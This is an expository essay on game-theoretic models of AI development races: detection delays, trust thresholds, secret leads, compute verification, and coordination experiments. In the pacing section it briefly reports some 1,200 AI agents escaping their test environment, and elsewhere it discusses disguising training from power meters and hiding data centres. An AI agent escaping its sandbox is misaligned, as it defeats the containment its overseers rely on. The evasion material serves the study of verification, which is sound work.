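Retaliation and forgiveness both depend on developers promptly seeing what their rivals do. If news arrives months late, a developer that stops cannot count on its rivals noticing in time to stop as well, and a developer that secretly breaks an agreement can build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh study late news of a stop in *Racing to Ruin* and late news of a breach in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

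### Where the race ends if everyone can see

*Racing to Ruin* models two developers that advance at the same constant speed until they stop. Neither can restart after stopping, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. Each developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so a developer that stops still earns from what it has built, but less and less if its rival continues. While either is still developing, a disaster may end both developers' profits, and the risk of this at any moment depends on the more advanced of their technologies. The risk disappears once both have stopped.

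A developer deciding whether to advance its technology a little further compares the rate at which its profit would grow with the rate at which disaster would arrive. Fudenberg and Koh imagine a developer that always assumes, when making this comparison, that its rival will stay where it is. This assumption is too optimistic, because a rival that kept advancing would take some of the developer's profit. The frozen-rival ceiling is the level of technology at which even this developer would stop.

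If developers observe each other instantly, no equilibrium goes past the ceiling. Suppose both developers reach it and one stops. The other now faces a frozen rival, so the optimistic comparison is correct and the remaining developer does best to stop at once. Each developer can therefore work out in advance that stopping at the ceiling ends the whole race. If it continued, it would get at most what it would get against a frozen rival, which is less than it gets by stopping, so both stop. Game theorists call this backward induction, which means reasoning from the last decision back to the earlier ones.

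The race can be dangerous even though it ends at the ceiling. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two developers divide a prize that grows with the technology, and the more advanced one gets the larger share. When they are level, a developer's profit grows at a rate of 0.8 per unit of progress, with 0.3 coming from the growing prize and 0.5 from a larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units. In the equilibrium they calculate, both developers go that far, and the chance of a disaster on the way is 78 per cent. If shares did not depend on progress, both would stop after about one unit, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster.

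The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead let the hazard persist at the highest level reached. Stopping then avoids only the extra danger of further progress, so the decision to stop depends on how fast the hazard is rising rather than on its current level. By their formula, the ceiling in the example disappears, because the extra profit from continuing always outweighs the extra danger. This version would better fit an AI system that stays dangerous after its developer stops work on it.

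### When nobody notices a stop

Now suppose that a developer learns that its rival has stopped racing only after a random delay, which averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. Until then, the developer can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh work out a case in which a developer's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The hazard λ is constant and larger than α, so the ceiling is at zero and each developer would like to stop immediately if the other did too. Both discount future profits at rate r. For every unit of current profit, racing forever is worth

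1/(r + λ − α + β).

A developer that stops first has a profit that shrinks at rate β, and it still faces the hazard. If the news reaches its rival before a disaster happens, the rival stops too, and from then on the profit is safe and worth 1/r times its current level. Stopping first is therefore worth

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

The two values are equal when ω(λ − α + β)/r = α, which gives the critical detection rate

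ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the critical rate is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If news arrives at a lower rate, racing forever is an equilibrium and is certain to end in disaster. There are also equilibria in which both developers stop, but neither gains by stopping first if its rival waits for news.

An average delay of 15 is long here, since a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. At the critical rate, the news has a one in sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster. That is enough because joint stopping is worth 10 and racing is worth only about 1.18. These numbers do not meet the paper's condition that r exceed α − β, though the values of joint stopping and racing are still finite. With r = 0.3, which meets the condition, the longest tolerable average delay falls to 5. Developers need faster news if progress is more profitable, but can manage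 with slower news if the technology is more dangerous, because danger reduces the value of an endless race by more than it reduces the value of stopping first.

Above the critical rate, the developers stop in this case, but each would rather stop second. A developer that continues alone for a while gains more advanced technology, and it can stop safely once it learns that its rival has stopped. The table compares stopping first with stopping second, using the original numbers.

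| Average delay | Value of stopping first | Value of going on until news of the rival's stop | Gain from being second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 | 0.07 |

Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by continuing and the first to give up loses the contest. When news arrives quickly, outlasting the rival gains a developer little, about 0.07 when the average delay is 0.01. Each unit of time in which both race lowers a developer's payoff by 7.5, so both would lose the whole gain in about a hundredth of a unit. The time developers waste holding out therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, and so does the distance by which they overshoot the ceiling.

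Fudenberg and Koh prove a limit on this overshoot that applies to every equilibrium. In the example, it means the chance of disaster is at most 17 per cent when the average delay is 0.01, and at most 1.5 per cent when it is 0.001. The true figures may be much lower. The limit applies only if the average delay is below about 0.05. Between that and 15, the race is certain to end but may not end soon.

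### How long a secret lead can grow

The later model replaces stopping with pacing, under which both developers advance only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between when a developer has a capability internally and when it deploys it. Rivals see a capability only once it is deployed, and only deployed models earn profits or create danger. A developer can therefore race for a time L before its rival sees anything, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L if safety moves at speed g. The rival then races too, but both have the same top speed, so it can never close the gap.

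Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and a safety speed of 0.5, as in their earlier example, but let the hazard above the safety threshold be a constant 0.9 instead of rising with the distance. Pacing is again worth 0.4. A breach would be worth about 0.345, the same as joint racing, if the rival responded at once and about 0.417 if it never responded. For a lag in between, it is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

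This reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61. Restraint is an equilibrium for lags up to this value, L*, and collapses beyond it. The table shows how L* changes with the hazard if everything else stays the same.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a developer gains nothing by breaching, even if its rival never responds. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in the narrower sense that neither developer gains by changing its whole plan at the start.

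These lags cannot be meaningfully converted into months. If one unit of time were a year, L* would be about seven months, but racing would then carry a 59 per cent chance of disaster each year, and the developers would value a dollar of next year's profit at about five cents now. The useful results are that L* exists and that it is shortest when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

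Leading laboratories use models internally before releasing them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's commentary of October 2026, says that about 95 per cent of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July were running an internal research model. Rivals would normally have had no way to measure that model. The incident also contradicts the assumption that only deployed models are dangerous. If internal models are dangerous too, a secret breach is less attractive, because the danger begins before any profit. But a breach that happens anyway endangers everyone while nobody outside the laboratory knows about it.

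Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside each company, such as the model-testing organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag. Amodei's proposal starts with such evaluators, who would have access much like an employee's. Without them, a rule that made developers test each model for longer before release would also lengthen the time in which rivals cannot see the model.

The longest tolerable delay may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a leader that pauses while a follower may secretly advance. Detecting the breach and responding to it must together take less time than the follower needs to catch up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the follower can catch up faster once the pause ends or breaks. In the paper's calibration, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after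 a year and 5.74 months after two. A ten-month detection time that would be good enough on the first day would therefore be too slow a year later. The paper recommends a standard that tightens with time, an earlier restart or extra safeguards.

### Knowing a rival's strength

Developers can use news of a breach to decide when to respond, but if they know in detail how capable a rival is, they can also judge how much they would gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous, but they assumed that the best performer always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, two states divide their effort between safety and performance. If one outperforms the other by d, its odds of winning are e^(md) to 1, where m measures how decisive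 a lead is. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent of the time.

In the main example, where enmity is high, the race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own if m is below 6, and more dangerous if m is above 6. States that discover a wide gap compete less, since cutting corners would not change the result. States that discover they are almost level sacrifice a great deal of safety to get ahead. Luck weakens this temptation, because a small improvement in performance no longer settles the race.

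Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this claim, so it built missiles quickly and had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Soviet progress clear, and the Americans rushed their own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. But one example of each situation is not enough to test the theory, and other differences between the cases could explain the results.

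In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger. If both states' safety choices count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses 45 per cent less safety than when only the winner's choice matters, because each now bears the consequences of the other's decisions.

For AI, this suggests that a monitor should report whether a developer has kept to the limit, without publishing how strong its models are. But a leader that waits for a follower to catch up, as in the pacing strategies of Fudenberg and Koh, also has to know how far behind the follower is. A small gap encourages the leader to wait under such a strategy, though in a decisive race for one prize it gives developers a reason to cut corners.

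### What outsiders can check now

Computing power is the most practical thing to monitor, because large training runs need many specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the task as finding the chips, setting aside those that could not support a large training run, and checking that nobody uses the rest for one. It notes that large training runs are only a stand-in for dangerous development, which nobody yet understands well enough to ban directly.

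Known data centres are the easier ones to check. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can reveal training that an operator has disguised as ordinary use of a finished model. Training repeats the same computation in step across many chips, which gives the power demand a regular rhythm. Over a long training run, the method catches most disguised training within a day. The best disguise the researchers found escapes detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needs 93 per cent more computing power to train an equally good model. A day is far shorter than any of the catch-up times above, so a secret lead is unlikely to develop at declared sites if both sides accept the meters.

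Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find them: satellite and infrared images, records from data-centre suppliers, inspections of suspect sites, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear facilities. Developers can also spread training over many small sites, which images and inspections may miss. Whistleblowers and records that follow each chip from the factory could still expose this. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it is possible to detect a facility with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That figure comes from a single analysis and, according to the same paper, researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. The paper also leaves open what should happen after a detection, although in the models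 above restraint depends as much on the response as on detection.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building compliance checks into the chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how its owner had used the chip, or block forbidden uses. Inspectors would test perhaps one processor in a thousand for manipulation. If a thousand had been manipulated, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. No such system is in international use, and older chips without the processor would remain a problem for years.

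Aarne and Petrie model how the speed of detection affects whether an agreement lasts. They set the value of a lasting agreement at 1, of winning a race at 1.5, and of losing or disaster at 0, with a 10 per cent chance that the race ends in disaster. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if the first to break it has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection should keep that chance near 50 per cent. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, which leaves little room for delay in detection. They acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a disaster. If losing is worth 0.3 and winning 1.5, the threshold is 68 per cent instead of 74.

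Their comparison of two chip designs shows a further trade-off. Chips that only report their use let a rival respond immediately, but they leave everyone with large amounts of unrestricted computing power available for a sudden race if the agreement collapses. Chips that block forbidden uses avoid this, but a state that got round the block would gain a large lead over rivals whose chips were still restricted.

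Auditors could start sooner, since they need access and records more than new hardware. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they spend on AI research, safety research and customers, and that third parties verify the reports. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing down needs this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on computers that nobody checks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think company logs alone would not withstand determined cheating, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. In their example, pacing cuts the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. If the error is a share of all computing power, a company could report 20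 per cent while spending 26.

No law requires the leading American companies to accept such audits. The White House accord that several of them signed in September 2026 says only that each company "should" adopt controls and audits, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out.

More thorough checks also reveal more secrets. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it would accept, not by technical calculation. Developers would have to make the same kind of decision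 about one another's data centres.

### A banned gas over eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has survived a large breach that went undiscovered for years. It required countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that concentrations of the gas had been falling much more slowly since 2012. Emissions had risen by about a quarter, which suggested new production that no country had declared.

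The measurements showed that someone was cheating, but not who. Within two months the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted to its investigators that they used the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites, and studies published in 2021 found that by 2019 emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

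The breach took more than five years to discover and less than two to repair. Repair was possible partly because the delay did little strategic harm. The foam makers gained a cheaper ingredient, but nobody gained a lead that lasted after the factories closed. The Chinese government had no evident interest in defending them, and no other country responded by making CFC-11 itself. By contrast, a developer that trained a forbidden model for five years, or for the 8.61 months of the calibration above, would keep what it had learned after inspectors closed the data centre.

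Aarne and Petrie expect that an AI agreement could recover from a breach if the offender had not gained too large a lead, and that the offender could win back some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections. But inspectors who found one secret data centre would not know how many others there were. The ozone scientists did not need to find every factory, because the amount of CFC-11 in the air showed that the extra production had ended everywhere. Secret training leaves no such trace in the air, so AI inspectors would have to account for the chips one site at a time.

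## A rival that may never stop

In the example with late news, slow detection makes restraint harder but never rules it out. Two developers that both want the race to end can still stop on an agreed date, because each knows the other will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh remove that knowledge in the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, where each developer is rational with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise races until disaster whatever happens. A rational developer cannot tell which kind of rival it has. The July 2026 draft calls p "trust", meaning the belief that a rival is rational.

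The never-stopping developer in the model ignores its own payoff, but a sensible developer could behave the same way. In the example, a developer's profit grows at a rate of α = 0.5 per unit of progress and the disaster hazard is λ = 1, so each developer gains by stopping if the other stops. A developer that believed the hazard was only 0.4 would continue even if its rival had stopped, and would harm that rival as much as an irrational developer would. So p also stands for the chance that a rival takes the danger seriously enough to stop, and new evidence of danger could raise it.

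### Stopping first and stopping together

As in the earlier example, a rival's progress erodes profit at a rate of β = 0.25, and the discount rate is r = 0.1. The detection rate is ω = 0.5, so news of a stop arrives after an average delay of 2. The table gives the value of each course of events to a developer, per unit of its current profit.

| Course of events | Value |
|---|---|
| The developer stops and its rival never does | 0.741 |
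| Both race until disaster | 1.176 |
| The developer stops first and its rival stops when the news arrives | 3.243 |
| The rival has stopped, and the developer races on until the news arrives | 5.455 |
| Both stop at once | 10 |

The fourth value is new. A developer that races beside a stopped rival still faces the hazard, but its profit grows and it stops as soon as it has proof. This is worth

(r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ − α)).

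A developer can stop first, without knowing whether its rival has stopped. It then gambles both that the rival is rational and that the news arrives before a disaster. Stopping is worth 3.243 with probability p and 0.741 otherwise, while racing on is worth 1.176. Stopping first therefore pays if the odds that the rival is rational satisfy

p/(1 − p) ≥ (1.176 − 0.741)/(3.243 − 1.176) = 0.21,

which means that p must be at least 17 per cent.

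Alternatively, both can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep. The temptation is then to race on past the date until there is proof that the rival has stopped. A developer that waits for proof gets 5.455 instead of 10 if its rival is rational. If its rival never stops, no proof ever arrives and it gets 1.176 instead of 0.741. Stopping on the date is the better choice if

p/(1 − p) ≥ (1.176 − 0.741)/(10 − 5.455) = 0.096,

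so p must be at least 9 per cent.

Both conditions have the same form as the tolerated failure rate in the one-shot game. A developer loses 0.435 by stopping beside a rival that never stops, and the two conditions differ only in what it gains if the rival is rational. Stopping first is worthwhile up to an 83 per cent chance that the rival never stops, and stopping together up to 91 per cent. These limits are high because a race this deadly is worth very little to either developer, so stopping risks only a third of that small value for a chance at a payoff of 10.

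### Three levels of trust

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the two thresholds divide trust into three zones, as long as stopping together requires less trust than stopping first.

In the low zone, here when p is below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both developers are rational. In the middle zone, between 9 and 17 per cent, rational developers stop at once in one equilibrium and never stop in another. In the high zone, above 17 per cent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. The chance that two rational developers race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the higher threshold to p, both measured in odds. When p is one half, its odds are 1 and the threshold's are 0.21, so the bound is 0.21², or about 4 per cent.

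The proof for the low zone relies on the fact that whoever stops first has had no news. That developer could instead race on until news arrives. Compared with stopping, racing on gains 0.435 if the rival never stops and loses 4.545 if the rival has just stopped. It would lose more if the rival had stopped long ago, but an old stop becomes less likely the longer the silence lasts. If the rival is rational and still racing, racing on loses at most 4.545, whatever date the rival plans to stop. When the odds that the rival is rational are below 0.096, the expected gain from racing on therefore exceeds the expected loss in every case, so no developer stops first and no news ever arrives.

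In the high zone, suppose the odds that a developer is rational are 1, and that a rational developer A has a probability of more than 0.21 of never stopping first. However long both go without stopping, its rival B still puts the odds that A is rational and waiting above 0.21. B is therefore better off stopping first, and eventually does. So either at least one of the two is certain to stop, or each has a probability of at most 0.21 of holding out forever. Since they decide independently, the chance that both hold out forever is at most 0.21 × 0.21.

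The bound is weak just above the threshold. It is 71 per cent when p is 20 per cent and 24 per cent when p is 30 per cent. It also covers only races that never end, so it leaves out any disaster that happens while two rational developers hold out before one of them stops.

Developers need more trust to stop when the technology is safer. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, a race is worth 2.222 and stopping alone beside a rival that never stops is worth 1.053, so a developer that stops by mistake now loses 1.170. Waiting for proof is also more attractive, since racing beside a stopped rival is worth 8.571 out of a possible 10. Stopping first requires a p of at least 38 per cent, and stopping together requires at least 45 per cent. The two thresholds have changed places, so the middle zone disappears, and every equilibrium is a race if p is below 38 per cent.

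Between 38 and 45 per cent, an agreed date does not work because each developer would rather wait for proof, but one developer can stop first and the other can follow when the news arrives. This gives poor protection, because news arrives at a rate of 0.5 and disaster at a rate of 0.6, so disaster comes first 55 per cent of the time, even when both developers are rational.

Impatience also raises the thresholds. The main example does not meet the condition that r exceed α − β, though the proof of the three zones does not need it. With a discount rate of 0.3, which meets the condition, and the hazard back at 1, the threshold is 19 per cent for stopping together and 47 per cent for stopping first. The low thresholds in the main example therefore depend on developers caring a great deal about profits far in the future.

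### Why faster news can destroy restraint

Faster news about whether developers have stopped helps a developer that stops first, because a rational rival learns of the stop sooner and follows sooner. But it also makes a developer that has agreed to stop on a certain date more tempted to break the agreement, because waiting for proof that its rival has stopped means less time in danger.

The table uses the original hazard of 1. Every equilibrium is a race if p is below both thresholds.

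| Average delay of news | p needed to stop together | p needed to stop first | Chance of disaster before news of a first stop arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% | 68% | 91% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% | 67% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 5.3% | 9% |

Suppose that p is 10 per cent. With an average delay of 2, rational developers can stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 1, waiting for proof that the other has stopped becomes too tempting, while stopping first is not yet worthwhile, so every equilibrium is a race. Restraint returns when the delay falls below about 0.83, because a rational rival then responds soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. By the formulas of Fudenberg and Koh, every equilibrium at this value of p is a race when the average delay is between 0.83 and 1.48.

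The restraint that returns is less safe than the restraint that was lost. Rational developers that stop on an agreed date face no further danger from each other. But if one stops first and the other waits for the news, the race continues until the news arrives. At a delay of 0.5, a disaster happens before the news arrives a third of the time.

This reversal occurs only within a narrow range of trust, with p between about 7 and 12 per cent in the example. With more trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before faster news spoils the agreed date. With less trust, rational developers race until detection becomes fast, and below 4.7 per cent they race even if news is instantaneous.

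The reversal hardly matters for safety in this example. When p is 10 per cent, both developers are rational in only one race in a hundred, and the other 99 end in disaster however good the monitoring is. With a hazard of 0.6, the reversal occurs when p is about 34 to 42 per cent, and both developers are rational in 12 to 18 per cent of races. The result is still a reason not to assume that every improvement in monitoring helps, but it is a weak reason to reject monitoring. Faster news also shortens secret breaches, an effect this version of the model leaves out.

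### Rational developers stop and disaster still comes

Proposition 10, the three-zone result, covers only what rational developers do. A single developer that never stops racing keeps the hazard at 1, so disaster is certain eventually.

When p is 90 per cent, rational developers can stop at once. The decision is easy for each of them because stopping has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.741, or about 9.07, nearly eight times the value of racing. Yet the outcome is safe only 81 per cent of the time, as in the stag hunt with a one-in-ten failure rate. In the other 19 per cent of cases, at least one developer never stops and disaster follows.

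| p | Highest chance that two rational developers race forever | Chance of disaster if rational developers stop at once |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | No limit: racing is also an equilibrium | 98.6% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 19% |
| 99% | Below 0.001% | 2% |

At 50 per cent trust, restraint between rational developers looks secure, but three in four races still end in disaster. Trust has to exceed 99.5 per cent to bring the chance of disaster below 1 per cent. A developer is willing to stop at a level of trust that the public would consider far too low, because it loses little by stopping and may save itself. But stopping does nothing to prevent a disaster caused by its rival.

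Even when a rational developer has good reason to trust its rival, the rival may never stop, and nothing the developer does can remove that danger. Racing would only give up the chance of mutual restraint with a rational rival. The remaining option is outside enforcement, including the use of force.

### The opposite case: a rival that may cooperate

Doubt about a rival can also sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's method comes from work on reputation in the early 1980s, when economists asked how a small suspicion about a player's character changes how everyone plays. The best-known result of that work concerns cooperation.

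Suppose the same prisoner's dilemma as before (R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1) lasts for exactly 1,000 rounds. In the last round, both developers race because their choices can't affect any later round, and by backward induction they race in every earlier round too. In laboratory experiments, however, players commonly cooperate for at least part of such a game.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains this with one small change. Company B thinks there is some chance that company A can only play tit for tat, though A is almost certainly an ordinary rational developer. If A ever races after B has held back, A reveals that it is rational. From then on the argument from the last round applies, and both race to the end. A rational A therefore imitates tit for tat, and B holds back because A will copy it.

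In the proof, if A races against a restrained B, it earns at most one round of the temptation payoff and then only the payoff from joint racing. If A keeps imitating tit for tat, it earns at least an amount that grows with the number of rounds remaining. With these payoffs and a 10 per cent chance of tit for tat, A prefers to keep up the imitation whenever more than 62 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds with any breach has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. In this example, the limit is about 330 in any equilibrium. In equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both companies, restraint holds for at least the first 937 rounds. They note that these limits are loose, so restraint could break down much later.

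A suspicion of only 1 per cent also works, but the limit on the final stretch grows from 63 rounds to 603. Restraint can even survive if B knows that A is rational, provided that A is not sure B knows. Both gain from restraint, so A keeps up the pretence and B pretends to believe it.

Kreps and colleagues also study a more natural assumption than the convenient one of a tit-for-tat rival. Each player suspects that the other would rather hold back than race when its opponent holds back, as a developer in a stag hunt would. The suspicion must be mutual, because if only one player is suspected of this preference, racing is the only equilibrium. With mutual suspicion, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back until the last few rounds, but they may not reach it, because each must also expect the other to start by holding back.

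Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that by varying the kind of irrationality players suspect in a rival, while keeping its probability as small as one likes, they can support any outcome in a long finite game that players could sustain in an endless one. A reputation model therefore cannot predict restraint without an argument that the particular suspicion it assumes is plausible. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

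The tit-for-tat result is less reassuring for AI developers than it first seems because, like the threat of a renewed race, it loses force as a decisive lead comes within reach.

A rational developer might also be tempted to build a reputation by pretending that it will never stop. This works in many contests, because an opponent does best to give way to a rival it believes will never stop. It does not work in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a developer that is certain its rival will never stop gets 1.176 by racing and 0.741 by stopping, so the pretence would lead the rival to race. The pretence would help only in a game where the best reply to a racer is to hold back.

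### Pauses that can end

In the model a developer that stops cannot start again, which makes the loss from a mistaken stop as large as possible. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts in this setting for future work, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a developer can pause for half a unit of time and resume without further loss if its rival has not stopped. The main benefit is that the developer loses 0.21 instead of 0.44 against a rival that never stops. If the developer can see at once whether its rival has followed, and a rational rival still responds by stopping for good, the trust needed to go first falls only from 17 to about 15 per cent, because a short pause also gives a rational rival less time to notice it.

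A country that can end its pause can also threaten to do so. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country restarts its own programme if it detects its rival's advance in time. The threat is credible if joint racing is worth more to the country than staying paused beside a racer (P above S). It deters a rational rival if the rival's chance of escaping timely detection is no more than (R − P)/(T − P), which is 50 per cent with the payoffs above. Monitoring must also cost less than the agreement gains each side over a race. The threat does not deter a rival that races whatever the others do, but the right to restart limits the losses such a rival can impose on a country that has paused.

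### How the danger arises

Fudenberg and Koh assume a constant hazard so that the developers face the same decision at every moment. If the hazard grows with the technology, restraint should require less trust as the technology advances. If each level of hazard is treated as permanent, a developer needs 38 per cent trust to stop first at a hazard of 0.6, 17 per cent at 1 and 7 per cent at 2. Two rational developers with 30 per cent trust might therefore race through the early stages and stop later, after running much of the risk. When the hazard is below α, no amount of trust is enough, because each developer would go on even if it knew that the other had stopped.

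Like the frozen-rival ceiling, the result holds only if the danger ends when development does. If the hazard stayed at 1 after both had stopped, joint stopping would be worth only 1/(r + λ), about 0.91, less than the 1.176 from racing, so even two developers that trusted each other completely would race.

The assumption that a second racer adds no danger matters here, as it did in the one-shot games. Suppose instead that each active developer adds a hazard of 1. Racing beside a never-stopping rival is then worth 1/1.85, or 0.54, while stopping is still worth 0.741. A rational developer would stop whatever it believed about its rival, and both trust thresholds would disappear. The same holds whenever the second racer adds a hazard larger than α, here 0.5. The never-stopping developer would still eventually cause a disaster, so p would still determine safety even though it no longer affected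 restraint.

### More rivals and weaker ones

If each developer's profit depends only on its most advanced rival, a developer among six would stop first only if it saw at least a 17 per cent chance that all five others were rational. If their types are independent, each would have to be about 70 per cent likely to be rational. In practice the figure would have to be higher, because all five have to learn that the first developer has stopped, and each has to trust the rest.

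Results for large groups are bleaker. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, study repeated games among many anonymous players, some of whom always take the same action. In a prisoner's dilemma with random partners, they find that cooperation is impossible when the number of such players is uncertain in a sufficiently smooth way. The main frontier AI companies are not anonymous, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, reach a similar conclusion for large groups whose members can identify one another, as long as the action the stubborn players repeat earns more than the group's average payoff. Racing meets this condition when everyone shares the disaster but only the racer gains speed. In their example of a public good, penalties on those who refuse to contribute can solve the problem, but rewards for contributing do not. Their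 theorems concern large populations, so they apply better to the many companies that could copy a dangerous model than to the few at the frontier.

Assuming that the rival that never stops is as capable as everyone else may make restraint look harder than it is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest treating the disaster as an unknown threshold that the most advanced technology may cross. A laggard then covers ground that the leader has already shown to be safe, so a leader that stops faces no danger until the rival catches up. In the example, a lead of about 0.66 units of time is enough to make stopping the better choice, even if the rival is certain never to stop. With a lead of 1, stopping is worth about 1.37 and racing 1.18.

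The formulas of Roussel and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. A state evenly matched with a racing rival pauses only if it regards disaster as nearly nine times as bad as victory is good. For a state that would win 80 per cent of the time at equal speeds, 2.9 times is enough, and a state that would win 95 per cent of the time pauses whatever its view of disaster. In that last case, the trailing rival, which keeps racing, wins about 19 per cent of the time, and the probability of disaster is about 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent against an equal rival.

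Roussel and colleagues describe a single race that somebody wins, so a leader can pause, win and end the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model nobody wins, and the safe period lasts only until the never-stopping developer catches up. A lead there only gives the restrained developer time, during which somebody else might stop the rival.

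## Simulated races with people and language models

The thresholds in the models depend on the assumption that developers know what each choice is worth and act on it. Nobody can rerun the AI race with different payoffs to see whether they do, but economists have had volunteers play games with a similar structure. In 2026, researchers had language models play one of these games.

### Doubt about the other players

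In the simplest game, players have no incentive to cheat, but they may doubt that the others will cooperate. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked each member of a group to choose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking. A player earned 20 cents more for each step up in the lowest number anyone chose, and 10 cents less for each step up in their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

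Nobody in this "weakest-link" game gains by choosing a lower number than the rest, so everyone choosing 7 is a strict equilibrium. Everyone choosing 1 is also a strict equilibrium. A player choosing between 7 and 1 does better with 7 as long as the chance that somebody else chooses 1 is below 50 per cent. In a pair, 7 is therefore the better choice even if the partner chooses 1 almost half the time, but in a group of 15 it is better only if each of the other 14 chooses 1 no more than about 5 per cent of the time.

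Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), reports that 12 of the 14 pairs in the 1990 experiment reached the best outcome. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber also collected results from similar experiments with other group sizes. The table shows where the groups stood in the fifth round.

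| Players per group | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Somebody chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Groups of six, roughly the number of companies at the AI frontier, ended at or near the bottom even though no member had a reason to cheat. Large groups that reached the bottom did not recover over more rounds, and they still found it hard to coordinate when their members could talk.

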